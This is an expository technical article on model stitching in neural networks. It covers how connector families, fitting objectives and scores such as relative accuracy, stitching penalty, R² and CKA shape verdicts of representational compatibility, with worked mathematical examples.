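# Stitching connectors: how the choice of transformation, training objective and data decides which neural representations count as compatible

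## What a connector is and what a verdict of compatibility claims

Model stitching is a method for comparing two trained neural networks. An experimenter joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other by fitting a small map between them, called a connector (also a stitching layer, stitcher or stitch), and measures how well the hybrid does its task. If it does about as well as the intact second network, the experimenter takes this as a sign that the two networks represent their inputs in compatible ways. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015) introduced the first 1x1 connector, which applies the same linear map at every position of an image. Most of the evidence since then comes from image classifiers, and how far it applies to language models is an open question.

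### The stitched network

A neural network computes its output in a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A layer's output for a given input is its activations, and its activations over all inputs are the network's representation at that layer. Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the layers. To stitch two trained networks, one chooses a layer boundary in each, called the cut, and freezes all the weights in both networks so that further training can't change them. The front network supplies the layers before its cut, and its activations there are the source representation. The receiver is the layers after the cut in the second network. The target representation is what the receiver normally gets from the second network's own early layers. The connector must turn the source representation into input that the receiver can use.

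In symbols, let $r$ be the early layers of the front network, $t$ the early layers of the second network, and $h$ the receiver. The intact second network is $h \circ t$, where $\circ$ means that the function on the right acts first. With a connector $s$ in place, the stitched network is

$$h \circ s \circ r .$$

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss, a number that grows as a network does its task worse, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the connector family, the set of maps from which the experimenter may choose $s$. The stitching loss is the smallest loss that any member of the family can reach:

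$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{S}}(r, h) = \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(h \circ s \circ r).$$

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) use this definition, with different notation, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. In one experiment, they trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks in each pair had the same architecture but different random starting weights. When they were stitched at any layer, the test error stayed within about three percentage points of the original.

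### An existence claim

A low stitching loss means that some map in $\mathcal{S}$ makes the hybrid work. This is a weaker claim than saying the two representations are the same. The map need not be unique, and its output need not resemble the target representation. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) fitted many connectors from different random starts between the same two small convolutional networks. At most layers, a weighted average of two good connectors was also a good connector. At the first three layers it was not, although the connectors reached high accuracy, so the same pair of networks evidently has several quite different solutions at those layers.

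The claim also depends on the connector family $\mathcal{S}$. If one family contains another, the larger one can only lower the stitching loss or leave it unchanged, because every map in the smaller family is still available. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that stitched networks came close to the accuracy of the originals when the connector could be any affine map on the channels (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant vector). Matrices of reduced rank, which can pass on only a limited number of independent directions, did significantly worse. The statement that two networks "can be stitched" is therefore incomplete without the family of connectors used.

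If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only the identity map, hardly any two networks are compatible. If it contains every function, even the raw image counts as a "compatible representation", because the connector could be a copy of $t$, the second network's own early layers. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if the connector is unrestricted and the receiver makes the best possible predictions from the target representation, perfect stitching is possible exactly when the source representation contains all the information about the labels that the target contains. How the front network encodes that information then has no effect on the result. Most experimenters want the encoding to matter, so they keep $\mathcal{S}$ small. For the same reason, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests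 stitching from an untrained network to gauge how much the connector learns on its own.

Between the extremes, choosing a family means choosing which differences not to count. Take $\mathcal{S}$ to be all orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections), and suppose that someone rotates the source representation by a fixed $U$. As $s$ runs through all orthogonal maps, so does $s \circ U$, and therefore

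$$\inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(h \circ s \circ U \circ r) = \inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(h \circ s \circ r).$$

The rotation does not change the verdict. The same argument applies to reorderings of the neurons, and to any other family of maps in which every map has an inverse and applying two maps in sequence gives another map in the family. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the family according to the invariances one wants, while keeping it simple.

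Compatibility can also hold in only one direction. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of a single layer in a network. The layer's input can always replace its output if the family of allowed connectors includes the layer itself. The reverse usually fails, since many layers discard information. They stitched 12,459 pairs of layers in image classifiers in both directions and compared the accuracies. The differences clustered around zero, but with heavy tails. They conclude that one good connector shows only that one representation can replace the other. To judge compatibility in both directions, they use the worse of the two results.

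A connector that works proves that the family contains one, but a failure may mean either that no such map exists or that the fitting did not find it. Experimenters cannot compute the infimum exactly when the receiver is a deep network, so they approximate it by gradient descent on a training set and then measure the loss on test data. Csiszárik and colleagues say that stitched performance is a lower bound on what the family can achieve, because the fitting can get stuck in poor local minima.

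The experimenter therefore chooses the connector family, the training objective, the data and the score. The objective is the quantity minimised in fitting, and it can be based on the true labels, the second network's outputs, the target representation or activations further along the receiver. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares these options. The connector family and the score determine what a verdict of compatibility means. Fitting then selects one connector from the family, depending on the objective and the data, and that connector's score may be a poor estimate of the best score possible within the family.

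### Relative accuracy, stitching penalty and explained variance

Relative accuracy is the accuracy of the stitched network divided by that of the intact second network. If the intact network classifies 90% of test images correctly and the stitched one 81%, the relative accuracy is 0.90. This ratio does not fall to zero when the connector transmits nothing. With ten equally common classes, the stitched network would still get about 10% of images right by guessing, which is a relative accuracy of 0.11. The ratio also does not show which images the network gets right. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy disagree on a fifth of all images if their mistakes never coincide, but the ratio between them is still 1.

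There is no agreed threshold for how well the hybrid must perform for two models to count as compatible. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls two models stitchable when the hybrid shows "limited performance degradation" compared with the target model, but gives no numerical limit. Almudévar and Ortega count a relative accuracy above 0.95 as high functional similarity.

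The stitching penalty is the loss or error of the stitched network minus that of the intact second network, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{S}}(r, h) - \mathcal{L}(h \circ t)$. In the example above, it is nine percentage points of error. Bansal and colleagues like it because it keeps the units of the task, so a penalty of 3% has a practical meaning. However, it doesn't show the starting accuracy. A nine-point drop gives the same penalty from 90% as from 45%, though the relative accuracies are 0.90 and 0.80.

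A penalty of zero or less means that the front network's layers work at least as well for the receiver as the receiver's own early layers did. (Bansal and colleagues write "non-negative", but their formula requires "non-positive".) They found a negative penalty when they put the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images in front of a receiver from a network trained on 10,000. The combined network did better than the second network had alone. The penalty measures how useful a representation is to one particular receiver, so two representations can differ considerably and still show a penalty near zero. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding a thousand coordinates of random noise to a representation, which leaves the penalty unchanged because the connector can give those coordinates zero weight. They count this as an advantage, and it is one if the question is about the task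 rather than everything the representation contains.

Explained variance, or R², leaves the receiver out. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the source and target activations for the same inputs, one input per row, with the average of each column of $Y$ subtracted. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert s(X) - Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y \rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. A value of 1 means that the connector reproduces the target representation exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always putting out the average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define the score for the best linear fit. Here too the family matters: Almudévar and Ortega prove that the best attainable R² cannot fall when the family grows.

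R² weights each direction in the target representation by its variance, but the receiver may weight them quite differently. Suppose the receiver distinguishes cats from dogs by a direction that carries 1% of the variance. A connector that reproduces everything except that direction has an R² of 0.99 and loses the distinction. Csiszárik and colleagues started with the linear connector that fits the target representation best, and trained it further so that the stitched network would reproduce the second network's output probabilities. The outputs matched more closely, while R² fell. R² had to fall because the connector started at the best possible fit, but the closer match in outputs shows that the best fit to the activations was not the best connector for the receiver.

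A very high R² is still good evidence that two layers will stitch well. In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, the probability that a pair of layers had a relative accuracy above 0.95 approached 1 as R² approached 1. A low R² is only weak evidence that a pair will stitch badly, because many pairs with a low R² also stitched well.

### No connector, full fine-tuning and linear probes

Bansal and colleagues explain why to fit a connector, and why to keep it small, by comparing stitching with three other ways to test a representation.

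The most literal test of compatibility, plugging the front network straight into the receiver, fails when the two networks merely order their neurons differently. If we reorder the neurons at the cut in one of two identical networks, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it, both networks still compute the same function. But if we then join the front of one to the back of the other, the receiver's weights multiply the wrong activations. Separately trained networks have no common order of neurons. Lenc and Vedaldi tried plugging networks together directly, with AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, as the receiver and a similar network trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the front. Without a connector, the hybrid put the wrong class first for more than 99% of images. With a fitted connector, the error was 43% at the first convolutional layer, the same as for the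 intact AlexNet, and 50% at the fifth.

Csiszárik and colleagues report a similar baseline for two networks trained on CIFAR-10. With no transformation at the cut, the average cross-entropy between the second network's outputs and the hybrid's was 6.99 for one architecture and 4.69 for the other. A hybrid that gave all ten classes equal probability would score about 2.3. The unconnected hybrids did worse because they put high probability on wrong classes.

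At the other extreme, full fine-tuning lets training change every weight after the cut, and that many free weights can compensate for a bad representation. Bansal and colleagues froze the early layers of an untrained ResNet-164, a very deep image classifier whose weights were still random, then reset the later layers and trained them on the task. The result was good enough that the random layers could be mistaken for trained ones. A small connector between frozen halves can compensate much less. When they stitched random early layers to a trained receiver, the penalty was high, especially at deep cuts.

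A linear probe drops the receiver and trains a linear classifier directly on the representation. An early layer may contain everything the later layers need, but not in a form that a linear classifier can separate, so a probe will generally rank an early layer of a good network below a late layer of a worse one. Stitching lets an experimenter compare early layers fairly because the receiver's nonlinear layers decode the representation. A probe also does not show whether another network could use the representation.

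### Centred kernel alignment

Many studies set stitching results beside centred kernel alignment (CKA), a geometric index of similarity that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks. To compute it, one runs the same inputs through both networks and makes a table for each network with one entry for every pair of inputs. The entry is the inner product of the two activation vectors, after subtraction of the average. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it, and runs from 0 to 1. For activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ with centred columns, the usual linear version is

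$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\mathsf T} Y \rVert_F}.$$

Rotating or reflecting either representation, or multiplying it by a constant, leaves the value unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others generally changes it.

CKA needs no labels, receiver or training. But, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out, it doesn't show how to turn one representation into the other, and it can disagree sharply with stitching. Bansal and colleagues compared a network trained with labels on CIFAR-10 to one whose features came from SimCLR, which learns without labels. CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately produced a disagreement by stitching a network to itself. They started the connector at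 the identity map and trained it to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations without hurting task performance. CKA dropped below 0.7, while accuracy hardly changed.

Using CKA also involves choosing a family of connectors. Almudévar and Ortega found that, in fully connected networks, CKA closely tracks the R² of a connector that can only rotate, reflect and rescale, with a linear relation between the two accounting for about 94% of the variation.

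## One map shared by every position: 1x1 convolutions and token-wise connectors

In a convolutional network, the activations for one image at a cut form an array of height × width × channels. Each position in the height × width grid holds one number per channel, which measures how strongly some feature is present there. The usual connector between two such networks is a 1x1 convolution, which recombines the channels with the same linear map at every position, without mixing positions. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* uses this connector, with an added constant vector, at nine cuts in ResNet-18 and six in VGG-16, two common image classifiers.

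### How the shared map works

Suppose that the source representation has $c_1$ channels, the target has $c_2$, and their grids have the same size. The connector consists of a matrix $M$ with $c_2$ rows and $c_1$ columns, and a vector $b$ of $c_2$ constants. If $x_p$ is the list of source activations at position $p$, the output there is

$$y_p = M x_p + b .$$

The same $M$ and $b$ apply at every position. Each output channel at a position is a weighted sum of the source channels there, plus a constant. With two channels, for example, a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0) swaps the channels and doubles the one that was first.

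The "1x1" is the size of the kernel, the window of positions that a convolution uses to compute one output. A 3x3 kernel covers a position and its eight neighbours, and applies a separate matrix to each of the nine positions.

Transformers, the other main type of network in these experiments, have tokens instead of grid positions. In an image transformer, a token is a list of numbers that initially describes one small patch of the image. The connector applies the same affine map to every token, just as a 1x1 convolution does at every grid position. Bansal and colleagues stitched two vision transformers with a 768 × 768 matrix because each token has 768 numbers. The length of a token can change at the cut, but the number of tokens normally can't. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* defines the connector as a map from $k$ tokens of one length to $k$ tokens of another.

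Sharing the map also makes one kind of fitting easy. In direct matching, the experimenter wants the connector's output to be as close as possible to the target representation. The squared distance between them is a sum over images and positions, and the same $M$ and $b$ occur in every term. One can therefore list all positions of all images in a single table. With $N$ images and $h \times w$ positions, the source table $X$ has $Nhw$ rows and $c_1$ columns, and the target table $Y$ has the same rows and $c_2$ columns. Adding a column of ones to $X$ takes care of the constants. Call the result $\tilde{X}$. What remains is ordinary linear regression:

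$$\min_W \lVert \tilde{X} W - Y \rVert_F^2, \qquad W = \tilde{X}^{+} Y,$$

where $\tilde{X}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a standard matrix formula for least squares. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, fit connectors in this way to 100 images from CIFAR-10. On a 32 × 32 grid, 100 images give 102,400 rows, and a source with 64 channels gives only 65 unknowns per target channel. (Neighbouring positions in an image tend to be similar, so the rows are worth fewer than 102,400 independent examples.) The task loss has no such formula, so there the experimenter still needs gradient descent.

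### How many parameters the sharing saves

A connector with a $k \times k$ kernel has $k^2 c_1 c_2 + c_2$ parameters, including the $c_2$ constants. The table gives the parameter counts for 64 channels in and out on a 32 × 32 grid, the size of the early activations in a ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10. The last row is an affine map that shares no parameters across positions, so every output value can depend on every input value through its own weight.

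| Connector | Positions read for each output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1x1 kernel | 1 | 4,160 |
| 3x3 kernel | 9 | 36,928 |
| 5x5 kernel | 25 | 102,464 |
| 7x7 kernel | 49 | 200,768 |
| 9x9 kernel | 81 | 331,840 |
| Unrestricted affine map | 1,024 | about 4.3 billion |

The last figure comes from the 65,536² weights that connect the 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 numbers on each side of the connector. A 1x1 connector is a special case of this matrix. If we list the activations position by position, the 1x1 connector's matrix has $M$ repeated 1,024 times down its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

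If the map were not shared across positions, direct matching on CIFAR-10 would be close to meaningless. An unshared map has more than 65,000 unknowns for each output number, but the training set has only 50,000 images. As long as no image's source activations are a linear combination of the others', the map can reproduce any target exactly on the training images, even random numbers. The 1x1 connector has only 65 unknowns per output channel and must fit 51.2 million rows, one for each position in each image.

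Sharing one matrix reduces the number of weights by a similar factor in the vision transformers of Bansal and colleagues. These networks divide a CIFAR-10 image into 64 patches, so an unrestricted linear map between the patch tokens would need about 2.4 billion weights, while the shared matrix needs 589,824.

### What the shared map cannot do

A 1x1 connector can't move information from one position to another. If the front network's features were all one position too far to the left, no choice of $M$ and $b$ could correct the shift, although a 3x3 kernel could. A 1x1 connector also can't treat the corners of the image differently from the centre. Wider kernels have this restriction too, because a convolution applies the same weights at every position, so even a very wide kernel can't mirror an image from left to right.

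To explain why such restrictions are desirable, Bansal and colleagues imagine randomly shuffling the positions of the source representation, in the same way for every image. The shuffle only reorders the numbers, so it is an orthogonal map, and CKA computed on all the activations of an image as one long list stays exactly the same. But the shuffle destroys the image's spatial structure, so a convolutional receiver, which relies on patterns among neighbouring positions, could extract little useful information from the result.

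A 1x1 connector cannot repair the damage. Let $P$ be the shuffle. Since the connector $s$ does the same thing at every position, it makes no difference whether we shuffle first or apply the connector first:

$$h \circ s \circ P \circ r = h \circ P \circ s \circ r .$$

The receiver $h$ gets a shuffled grid whatever 1x1 connector $s$ we choose, so stitching can reveal that the shuffled representation is worse. An unrestricted orthogonal connector could undo $P$ and hide the difference. The amount of harm depends on the cut, because many image classifiers average each channel over all positions just before the final classification, and at a cut directly before that step the shuffle would do no harm.

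The restriction matters less for transformers. A plain vision transformer adds position information to its tokens once, at the input. Its later layers combine tokens by content and ignore their order. Shuffling the patch tokens at a later cut therefore leaves the output unchanged, so stitching would not detect the shuffle, and neither does CKA.

Almudévar and Ortega found their close match between CKA and the R² of a restricted connector in fully connected networks, which have no spatial grid. They excluded convolutional networks because CKA ignores spatial layout while a 1x1 connector preserves it, so they consider the comparison mathematically inconsistent.

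### Why not a wider kernel?

Every 1x1 connector is a 3x3 connector with zero weights for the eight neighbours, so a wider kernel can't raise the lowest attainable loss. To test whether a wider kernel helps in practice, Bansal and colleagues stitched two ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, with kernels of size 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The kernel size had "minimal impact" on the test error, even though at a cut with 64 channels the largest connector has about 80 times as many parameters as the smallest.

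This is reassuring for pairs of that kind, but it was an easy case because both networks had the same architecture and learned from the same images, so their grids already corresponded position by position. The 1x1 connector also came close to the intact network's error, which left little room for wider kernels to improve on it. We can't infer from this result what a 9x9 kernel would do for a front network that has a different layout or is untrained.

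Bansal and colleagues chose the 1x1 kernel for a different reason. Their rule is that the stitched network should belong to the same class of architectures as the receiver's original network. In a plain convolutional network, a 1x1 connector satisfies this because the layer after it can absorb it. Suppose that the next layer has a 3x3 kernel, with a matrix $K_\delta$ for each offset $\delta$ from the central position. Fed with the connector's output, it computes

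$$\sum_\delta K_\delta (M x_{p+\delta} + b) = \sum_\delta (K_\delta M)\, x_{p+\delta} + \text{constant},$$

which is again a 3x3 convolution, now acting directly on the source representation. (At the edges of the image, where networks usually fill in zeros, the constant needs a small correction.) A 3x3 connector followed by a 3x3 layer would amount to a 5x5 layer, which the original architecture doesn't have.

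The rule matters for what Bansal and colleagues call stitching connectivity. To test for it, one replaces the first layer of a trained network with the first layer of another that has the same architecture, then the first two layers, and so on, fitting a connector each time. This gives a chain of hybrids from one network to the other. If every hybrid performs well, the two networks are stitching-connected. Bansal and colleagues conjecture that this holds for almost all pairs of networks that ordinary training produces. Because the hybrids have the same architecture as the originals, they are solutions that the architecture itself allows. With more powerful connectors, the hybrids might perform well because of the added capacity.

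In residual networks such as ResNet-18, however, the absorption isn't always exact. These networks add each block's input to its output, often through a path that leaves the input unchanged. If the cut comes before such a block, the path would need its own 1x1 convolution to absorb $M$. The hybrid then has slightly more freedom than the original architecture, because it has one extra linear map on the channels.

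### Batch normalisation around the convolution

The connector in these experiments is in fact three layers: a batch normalisation, the 1x1 convolution and a second batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately. It subtracts the channel's average, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a trained factor and adds a trained constant. During training the average and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. At test time they are fixed numbers, which makes the whole operation an affine map: $x \mapsto Dx + e$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix. The three layers together then compute

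$$D_2\bigl(M(D_1 x + e_1) + b\bigr) + e_2 = (D_2 M D_1)\,x + \text{constant}.$$

The convolution and its normalisation layers together compute one affine map on the channels, which a single 1x1 convolution with a bias could also compute. Bansal and colleagues therefore say that the normalisation layers add no capacity and only help the optimisation. With 64 channels on both sides, these layers add 256 trained parameters.

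The argument assumes that the connector can be any affine map. If $M$ has to be orthogonal, $D_2 M D_1$ is generally not orthogonal, because the normalisation stretches some channels more than others. Wrapping an orthogonal matrix in batch normalisation therefore gives a larger family than the orthogonal maps. The fixed averages also depend on how the connector is fitted, specifically on which images it saw while the network was updating them.

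### Unequal channels and unequal grids

Since $M$ can be rectangular, a connector can join layers with different numbers of channels, but it cannot create independent directions. If it goes from 16 channels to 128, its outputs at all positions lie in a 16-dimensional slice of the receiver's 128-dimensional input space. Bansal and colleagues stitched ResNet-18 networks with widths from a quarter to twice the normal number of channels. The early layers of a wider network improved a narrower one, but the reverse did not hold. This may be due to the narrow network's poorer features or the bottleneck in the connector, and the experiment does not separate the two.

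Unequal grids need an additional step. Networks often shrink the grid as they go deeper: in the ResNet-20 that Almudévar and Ortega use, it goes from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8. Balogh and Jelasity resize each channel to the target's grid by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new value as a weighted average of the nearest old ones, and then apply the 1x1 connector. The order of the two steps is immaterial. The weights $w_i$ in the average sum to 1, so

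$$\sum_i w_i (M x_i + b) = M \sum_i w_i x_i + b .$$

Almudévar and Ortega put the resizing after the convolution and use adaptive pooling, which condenses regions of the grid to reach the required size.

Resizing has no trained parameters, but it mixes neighbouring positions and can lose information. Shrinking a 32 × 32 grid to 8 × 8 leaves one position for every sixteen. Enlarging a grid by interpolation produces a smooth result without the fine detail that an early layer would normally supply. When stitching fails between grids of different sizes, the resizing may be the cause, even if the channels encode compatible features.

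To separate such structural obstacles from real differences between representations, Almudévar and Ortega stitch convolutional networks only to convolutional networks, and fully connected networks only to fully connected ones. Within each type they mix designs freely. For example, a ResNet-20 with ten possible cuts and a MobileNetV3 with thirteen give 130 pairs of layers. They do not test transformers.

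### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Listing the positions of an activation grid one after another turns it into a sequence of tokens. Applying a 1x1 convolution and then flattening the grid this way gives the same result as flattening first and then applying one map to every token, so a 1x1 convolution followed by flattening is a natural connector from a convolutional network to a transformer. *ReStNet* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form, a two-dimensional convolution and then flattening, in a method for assembling networks that fit the memory of small devices. In *KLAS*, which also aims to reduce the resources needed for deployment, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) say that 1x1 convolutions often suffice between convolutional layers with similar channel counts and grid sizes, while mismatched representations may need more complex maps. They report that their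 method for choosing where to cut the networks produces workable hybrids of residual networks and Swin transformers, which keep their tokens in a grid.

Wang and colleagues put the early layers of a ResNet18 in front of a small Swin transformer and trained about 30,000 parameters. The kernel was probably 1x1, because a 3x3 kernel would need 55,296 weights even between the two networks' narrowest layers, which have 64 and 96 channels. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the hybrid classified 99.72% of images correctly, compared with 99.49% for the intact transformer and 97.78% for the intact ResNet18.

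This is weak evidence of compatibility. Wang and colleagues chose the cut where CKA was highest, and both networks had already been trained on ImageNet. A connector with so few parameters fits only in the ResNet18's earlier layers, where there are few channels, so most of the hybrid's 26.74 million parameters must belong to the transformer. A receiver that large could probably classify ten easy categories from many kinds of early visual features, and without an untrained front network for comparison, the experiment can't show how much the trained one contributed.

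## Affine, linear and orthogonal connectors

If the matrix and constants of a 1x1 or token-wise connector can take any values, the connector can correct many kinds of difference between two representations. Restricting these values gives a smaller family of maps and a stricter test of compatibility. Most experiments use orthogonal maps, orthogonal maps with one scale factor, linear maps or affine maps.

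### What each family can undo

Let $x$ be the list of source activations at one position. The table gives the number of adjustable values when source and target both have 64 channels.

| Family | Map | Adjustable values | Differences it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $Qx$, with $Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I$ | 2,016 | rotation and reflection |
| Orthogonal with scale | $sQx$, with $s > 0$ | 2,017 | the same, and overall size |
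| Linear | $Mx$ | 4,096 | the same, and unequal stretching |
| Affine | $Mx + b$ | 4,160 | the same, and a shifted mean |

Each family contains the one above it. Setting $s = 1$ turns the second into the first, $sQ$ is one possible choice of $M$, and an affine map with $b = 0$ is linear.

The families also differ in what they can discard. An orthogonal map between representations of equal width preserves all distances, so two images are as far apart in the connector's output as in the source. A linear map can give a direction zero weight or multiply a direction with little variance by a hundred, so a linear connector can remove coordinates that contain only noise, which an orthogonal connector would pass on at full strength.

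A good argument for allowing unequal stretching is that it can leave the network's function unchanged. If we multiply the activations at a cut by an invertible matrix, and the weights of the next linear layer by its inverse, the network computes the same outputs and so fits the labels equally well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) cites theoretical work in which training with the cross-entropy loss determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map. On this view, the stretching of a coordinate is as arbitrary as the order of the neurons. But stretching also changes which images lie close together, so an experimenter who wants compatibility to depend on those distances may prefer orthogonal maps.

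Strictly, an orthogonal matrix is square. If the layers have different widths, one can pad the narrower representation with zeros or use a rectangular matrix that rotates one subspace and drops the rest. Even an "orthogonal" connector from a wide layer to a narrow one therefore discards part of the representation.

### Closed forms

In direct matching, all four families have an exact solution. Let $A$ and $B$ hold the source and target activations, with one row per input, or one row per position for a 1x1 connector. Centring subtracts each column's mean from both matrices. The best constant vector is then zero, so linear and affine maps fit equally well. Fitting an orthogonal map to centred activations also corrects the mean with no extra step.

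For linear maps the solution is the pseudoinverse formula from ordinary regression, $M = A^{+}B$. (The matrix is now on the right because the activations are in rows.) For orthogonal maps, the task of minimising $\lVert AQ - B \rVert_F^2$ is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\lVert AQ - B \rVert_F^2 = \lVert A \rVert_F^2 + \lVert B \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^{\mathsf T} A^{\mathsf T} B),$$

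where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on $Q$, because a rotation doesn't change the size of $A$. The singular value decomposition writes $A^{\mathsf T}B$ as $USV^{\mathsf T}$, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal and $S$ diagonal. The diagonal entries $\sigma_i$, the singular values, are never negative. With $Z = U^{\mathsf T} Q V$, the trace becomes $\sum_i \sigma_i Z_{ii}$. Since $Z$ is orthogonal, none of its entries exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when $Z$ is the identity. The solution is therefore

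$$Q = UV^{\mathsf T}.$$

Csiszárik and colleagues use both formulas for stitching.

Let $N = \sum_i \sigma_i$, which mathematicians call the nuclear norm of $A^{\mathsf T}B$. The best scale factor is $s = N / \lVert A \rVert_F^2$, and the explained variance in the two orthogonal families is

$$R^2_{\text{orth}} = \frac{2N - \lVert A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert B \rVert_F^2}, \qquad R^2_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{N^2}{\lVert A \rVert_F^2 \, \lVert B \rVert_F^2}.$$

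Exchanging $A$ and $B$ leaves the second score unchanged, but generally changes the first.

### One stretched coordinate

Suppose $A$ has two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, and $B$ is the same except that its first coordinate is three times as large. Averaged over inputs, $\lVert A \rVert_F^2$ is 2, $\lVert B \rVert_F^2$ is 10, and $A^{\mathsf T}B$ is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, so $N = 4$.

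| Direction | Orthogonal | Orthogonal with scale | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| From $A$ to $B$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| From $B$ to $A$ | −1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The best orthogonal connector from $A$ to $B$ leaves the activations unchanged. The first coordinate is then a third of its size in $B$, which gives an average squared error of 4 against a total variance of 10. If the connector can also scale all coordinates by a common factor, the best factor is 2. The first coordinate is then still too small and the second too large, but the error falls to 2. An affine connector can multiply only the first coordinate by 3, which reproduces $B$ exactly.

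In the other direction, the orthogonal connector has the same squared error of 4, but the target's variance is only 2, so R² is −1. This is worse than always predicting the average, which scores 0, even though the two representations contain exactly the same information. A low orthogonal score may therefore mean only that the two networks' activations differ in size.

Adding 5 to the first coordinate of $B$, without centring, shows the difference between linear and affine maps. A linear connector from $A$ to $B$ can't add the constant, so its R² is −1.5. The affine connector still has an R² of 1.

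Preprocessing can change the family without changing its name. If an experimenter first rescales each coordinate of $A$ and $B$ to variance 1, the stretch in this example disappears and an orthogonal connector scores 1 in both directions. The complete map, including the rescaling before and after the rotation, is then no longer orthogonal. (Rescaling the coordinates would not remove a stretch along a diagonal.)

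### A larger family cannot lower the best score

The argument that a larger family cannot raise the stitching loss works for any error $E$. If the family $\mathcal{S}$ lies inside $\mathcal{T}$, every map in $\mathcal{S}$ is also available in $\mathcal{T}$, so

$$\inf_{\mathcal{T}} E \le \inf_{\mathcal{S}} E .$$

With R², a lower error means a higher score, because the variance of the target doesn't depend on the connector.

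Almudévar and Ortega checked the inequality on their 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers with 14 architectures. For each pair, they computed R² for orthogonal, orthogonal-with-scale and affine maps. The scores followed the predicted order for every pair. Because the inequality is proven, any other result would have suggested a fault in the fitting, so the experiment mainly checks the optimisation.

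That check was worthwhile because they did not use the Procrustes formula for convolutional layers. Instead, they fitted the connector by gradient descent with a penalty of $0.1\,\lVert Q^{\mathsf T}Q - I \rVert_F^2$, which discourages departures from orthogonality but doesn't rule them out. They call these maps "(quasi-)orthogonal". The best penalised map can't have a larger squared error than the best orthogonal map, because the orthogonal map has no penalty and would then have the lower total loss. Its error may be much smaller. In the stretching example from $A$ to $B$, with the squared error summed over both coordinates, the best penalised map multiplies the first coordinate by about 1.94. Its R² is 0.89, compared with 0.6 for exactly orthogonal maps and 0.8 for those with a scale factor. In a real network, the amount of stretching the penalty allows depends on the number of channels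 and the size of the activations, but the "orthogonal" scores for convolutional layers may well be too high.

The proof applies only to the quantity that the fitting minimises, measured on the data used for fitting, and only if the fitting finds the minimum. Direct matching minimises a distance between activations, so the proof does not cover the receiver's accuracy afterwards. Suppose that the target representation is a single number, +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that the receiver classifies any input above 0.45 as a cat. The source is the same number with 0.5 added or subtracted at random. Least squares multiplies the source by 0.8 to dampen the noise, which gives an R² of 0.8. But half the cats have a source value of 0.5, which becomes 0.4, so the receiver classifies them as dogs and overall accuracy is 75%. An orthogonal connector for a single number can only keep or reverse its sign.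 Here it keeps the sign, which gives a lower R² of 0.75, but the receiver classifies every animal correctly.

Language models show the same kind of reversal. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares maps between the final layers of models that each learned a single language, for 36 pairs of languages. On test data, affine maps had lower squared error for all 36 pairs, but Procrustes maps were better for all 36 at retrieval, where the mapped activation must be closer in angle to its true counterpart than to any other candidate. On average, Procrustes maps ranked the true counterpart first 11 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 8 to 14). The paper attributes this to orthogonal maps preserving angles, which retrieval compares. The retrieval test doesn't involve a receiver, but the results show that the choice of score can reverse the ranking of two families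 of maps.

### Which family gives the better stitched network?

Csiszárik and colleagues stitched image classifiers and found that Procrustes connectors were as accurate as least-squares connectors on later layers. There, the least-squares connectors' freedom to stretch directions unequally evidently didn't help the receiver. They claim this only for later layers, so an orthogonal connector may still reduce accuracy at earlier ones.

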